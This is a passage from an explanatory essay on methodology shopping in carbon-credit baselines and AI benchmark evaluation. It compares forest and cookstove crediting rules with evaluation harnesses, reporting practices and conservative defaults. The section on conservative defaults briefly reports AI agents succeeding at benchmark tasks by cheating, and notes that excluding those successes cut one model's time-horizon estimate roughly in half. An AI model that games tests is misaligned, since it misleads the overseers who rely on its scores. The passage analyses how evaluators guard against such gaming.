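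CCQI's main concern is the ten-year average, which makes the baseline too high when deforestation is falling. CCQI gives an example in which deforestation declines in a straight line and stops by 2050 even without any projects. The average for 2011–2020 is then 30% higher than the average for 2021–2026, the period it is supposed to predict.

The effect on credits depends on how much the project achieves. If the baseline is too high by a share i of the true baseline, and the project reduces emissions by a share e, then

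credits issued ÷ credits deserved = 1 + i/e

A baseline set 30% too high inflates credits proportionally more for less effective projects. A project that halves emissions gets 1.6 times the credits it deserves, and one that cuts them by 10% gets four times what it deserves.

### How projects can still benefit from errors

Even if the risk maps are right on average, they will overstate the risk for some forests and understate it for others. Suppose two projects would each avoid 100,000 tonnes of emissions and need 80,000 credits to cover their costs, but the map's errors mean that one would receive 150,000 credits and the other 50,000. Only the first goes ahead, so buyers get 150,000 credits for 100,000 tonnes. This over-crediting happens without anyone choosing a method. CCQI points out that developers may also know things about a forest that the map misses, and choose land where the baseline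 is too high. Calyx Global gives the example of a well-protected reserve beside a deforestation frontier, which a map may treat as unprotected.

Developers can also wait to see results before choosing which areas to count. According to CCQI, VM0048 lets projects add areas retroactively where less deforestation occurred than Verra had predicted, and exclude some areas after registration. Suppose a project has two blocks of forest. The first was predicted to lose 100 hectares and lost 40, while the second was predicted to lose 50 and lost 90. The project avoided 20 hectares of clearing overall, but the developer can claim 60 by dropping the second block.

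The transition rules also left developers some choice over when to adopt VM0048. All 97 existing projects have to adopt it, but only at their first verification after the final map for their area has been available for six months. Verra also publishes free provisional maps, which it aims to release two to three months before the final ones. A developer could therefore have eight or nine months to estimate its new baseline and decide whether to verify early under the old one.

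Some projects verified early. By April, nine projects in Peru and the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia had requested verification, and Calyx Global expected six to avoid the new maps. It says some could not wait for the maps and others declined to. Researchers could test for methodology shopping by using the maps to calculate what each project stood to lose. If the projects facing the largest cuts were the ones that verified early, that would be evidence that the expected result influenced the timing.

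VM0048 also leaves developers to monitor deforestation in the project and estimate the carbon in each hectare, which they have tended to overestimate. Developers can also use another registry. Calyx Global counts more than 40 projects listed under a forest method from the Colombian registry Cercarbono, though this does not show that any left Verra.

In May 2026, project-ready data were available for only nine jurisdictions, including Peru, Colombia and Cambodia. Verra was still collecting basic data for many others, such as Indonesia and Bolivia. Existing projects do not have to move until their jurisdiction's maps are ready.

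### Labels, cookstoves and prices

Anyone can still use a method the Integrity Council has not approved if they sell the credits without its label. The council first decides whether a crediting programme qualifies and then assesses its methods. *Verra Wins ICVCM Approval for VCS Version 5* (2026) reports that the newest version of Verra's programme passed the first step on 2 September 2026, but this did not give every Verra credit the label.

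For cookstoves, the council's approved methods include Verra's VM0050. Verra issued the first labelled credits under that method in February 2026, to a project in Nigeria that makes and distributes efficient stoves (Verra, 2026). By August, according to its newsletter that month (2026), Verra was already seeking an expert review of a second version. Revisions can correct errors, but they may also give projects another method to choose from if they can keep using the old version.

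A label is more useful if it also controls the inputs. For example, a binding national value for the non-renewable share of wood would remove the choice that contributed most to over-crediting in the study by Gill-Wiehl and colleagues. In the earlier invented example, replacing the optimistic share of 90% with 30% reduces credits per stove from 1.54 to 0.51, which is still more than four times the cautious estimate because the developer's other inputs remain optimistic. A national value would also be wrong for districts where wood is much scarcer or more plentiful than average.

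A harmonised method used by several registries would stop developers from comparing registries by their formulas, but it would not necessarily reduce the number of credits. In the Ghana comparison, the draft of CLEAR, a newer method of this kind, gave an induction stove at least four times as many credits as the strictest metered option. The extra credits are justified if CLEAR measures savings more accurately, but if it doesn't, every developer who uses it will receive too many, even without methodology shopping.

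Developers have more reason to accept strict methods if buyers pay more for the resulting credits. Brady and colleagues say that each step up BeZero's rating scale is associated with a 40% higher price on average. But a project that loses 40% of its credits needs a 67% higher price to keep the same revenue, so one step up would leave its revenue 16% lower and two steps would leave it 18% higher. A project that loses 90% of its credits would need about seven steps to keep the same revenue. The 40% figure comes from a ratings company, and higher-rated projects may also command better prices for other reasons.

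More supply can offset such a premium. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines and tight liquidity provides further support* reports that prices for credits eligible for CORSIA, the offsetting scheme for international aviation, fell in January 2026 as newly eligible credits from Verra's cookstove and water-filter projects reached the market. CORSIA eligibility is separate from the Integrity Council's label, but either kind of approval can attract more sellers and reduce the premium that made approval worth seeking. According to Calyx Global, VM0048 projects in most developing countries cannot sell to airlines under CORSIA, which removes one possible reward for adopting the stricter method.

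### Common harnesses and tuning to them

In AI, the closest equivalent to VM0048 is a common harness that one evaluator uses for every model. This stops each developer from choosing its own prompts, tools and scoring. Zhang and colleagues endorse it as one valid way to compare agents, but warn that the ranking holds only for that harness.

In 2023, Hugging Face ran every model in its MMLU ranking with the same evaluation library, so developers could not shop for a favorable setting. But the library lowered some models' scores and raised others'.

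Berriche and colleagues tried to avoid such problems in their standard cybersecurity harness. They used a single language model as judge, with fixed instructions, and had it grade the meaning of each answer instead of requiring an exact format, so that a model would not lose marks over punctuation. They describe the harness as a diagnostic tool and do not claim that it is universally correct. Any bias in the judge will affect every score it produces.

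Evaluators also have to keep a common harness the same over time or retest the older models when it changes. OpenAI cites METR as a good example. METR uses a shared set of tasks, scoring rules and scaffolds, and re-evaluated models when it expanded the tasks and moved to new software.

Developers can still tune a model to a harness they know in advance, perhaps by training it on the harness's tools and answer format or on tasks like the ones in the test. Training can tie a model closely to one format. For example, the PayPal researchers' model's accuracy collapsed on some cases with a generic prompt.

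Tuning is harmless if the harness resembles the software that customers use. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models in Codex, its own coding product, at least as a baseline, because users will probably use the same interface. That is a good reason to include Codex, but a weak one for making it the only harness for every company's models. Evaluators can look for narrow tuning by adding a second harness that developers have not seen. Suppose two models score 70% in the public harness, but one scores 68% in the hidden harness and the other 50%. The second model's skill may not transfer well, though an ordinary incompatibility with the hidden harness could also cause the drop.

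Independent runs prevent developers from choosing the reported settings, but they give that choice to evaluators, who may know less about how to run the model.

### Recording settings and reporting ranges

Berriche and colleagues published their results in EveryEvalEver, a shared format for reporting evaluation results and how evaluators obtained them. A common format makes it easier to notice when two scores came from different prompts or scoring rules.

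Developers who record their settings can still choose flattering ones, and the record helps only readers who check it. It also leaves out discarded runs. OpenAI recommends that reports describe the model, scaffold, tools, budget and number of attempts, but its list omits the number of settings the evaluator tried before choosing one. For readers to trust that number, developers would have to register each run before starting it or let an outside auditor examine their internal records.

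Zhang and colleagues recommend going further by running every model in every harness, then publishing how much scores vary by model and by harness and how often the ranking reverses. Their own experiment needed 1,800 attempts, compared with 600 for testing the same models in one harness.

Reporting the range of results across an agreed set of settings stops a developer from hiding an unfavourable setting in that set. Someone still has to choose the set, and including a setting that few people would use can make the range too wide to be informative. For example, a customer can learn little about what to expect in ordinary use from Parupudi's range of almost 60 points for gemma4-31b. If a developer can decide which settings are reasonable after seeing the results, it can narrow the range by excluding the worst ones.

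### One method or a menu

Requiring a single method stops parties from gaining by choosing among methods, but it also subjects all of them to that method's errors. Allowing several methods lets each party use the one that fits its case, provided someone can tell whether a method fits or just produces a flattering result.

Suppose two forest projects each deserve 100 credits. Method A is accurate for forest near a road but overestimates remote forest. Method B does the opposite.

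| Rule | Forest near road | Remote forest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses the method that fits | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Each uses the method that gives more | 130 | 150 | 280 |
| Everyone uses A | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Everyone uses B | 130 | 100 | 230 |

Making either method mandatory produces a better total than shopping does, but a worse one than an honest choice. It also over-credits one project relative to the other. Disclosing the method would let an expert buyer correct the numbers, but a buyer who only counts credits would still favour the project that chose the flattering method.

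A single method is easiest to justify when parties have a lot to gain from choosing and outsiders cannot easily check whether the chosen method fits, as with forest baselines. A choice of methods is more valuable for AI agents, because a standard scaffold can leave out a feature that a model needs. Requiring the more detailed method can also lock in estimates that are too low, as Australia's coal-mine rule shows.

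### Designs between the two

Under a conservative default, parties keep some choice but must prove that they deserve a better number. As in the earlier tax model, the default works best if each party has only one verified alternative.

Benchmarks can apply the same principle to doubtful results. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so developers gain nothing from it. OpenAI notes that excluding successes achieved by cheating reduced METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 from roughly 13 hours to about 6.

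Another option is to make parties choose a method before they know the results. OpenAI recommends this for comparisons that use several harnesses. It works if the evaluator's questions are private or the data do not exist yet. On a public benchmark, a developer can run the test privately under every setting and then register the best one. Carbon developers can likewise try different methods on historical satellite images before choosing one, so the deadline for choosing has to come before the relevant data are available.

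Regulators could also prohibit parties from switching methods after they choose. This rule is more useful against random variation than against a method that always favours the company. Suppose two methods are right on average, but their errors are independent and change every year. A company that picks the more favourable result each year gains an average of 0.56 standard deviations, by the best-of-k formula. If it has to keep its first choice for five years, it gains that amount only in the first year, or about 0.11 a year on average. But if one method always favours the company by the same amount, the company can choose that method at the start and keep the full advantage every year.

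If a party must also report a second figure using a reference method, it can still present its preferred result, and readers have a basis for comparison. Companies' two figures for electricity and ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra both follow this approach. However, OpenAI still compared Astra's higher score with rivals' scores from the standard harness. A rule requiring the second figure therefore also needs to require comparison tables to use it.

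Carbon credits need a stronger rule because a registry has to issue a specific number of them, whatever else it publishes. The registry could calculate its own reference figure and issue credits for the lower of that figure and the developer's. If both figures are right on average and have independent errors of 20%, the lower one will be about 11% too low on average. A developer who shops for a very high figure will usually receive the reference amount instead, which is right on average. The rule therefore caps the gain from methodology shopping, but the shopper still receives slightly more credits than an honest developer.
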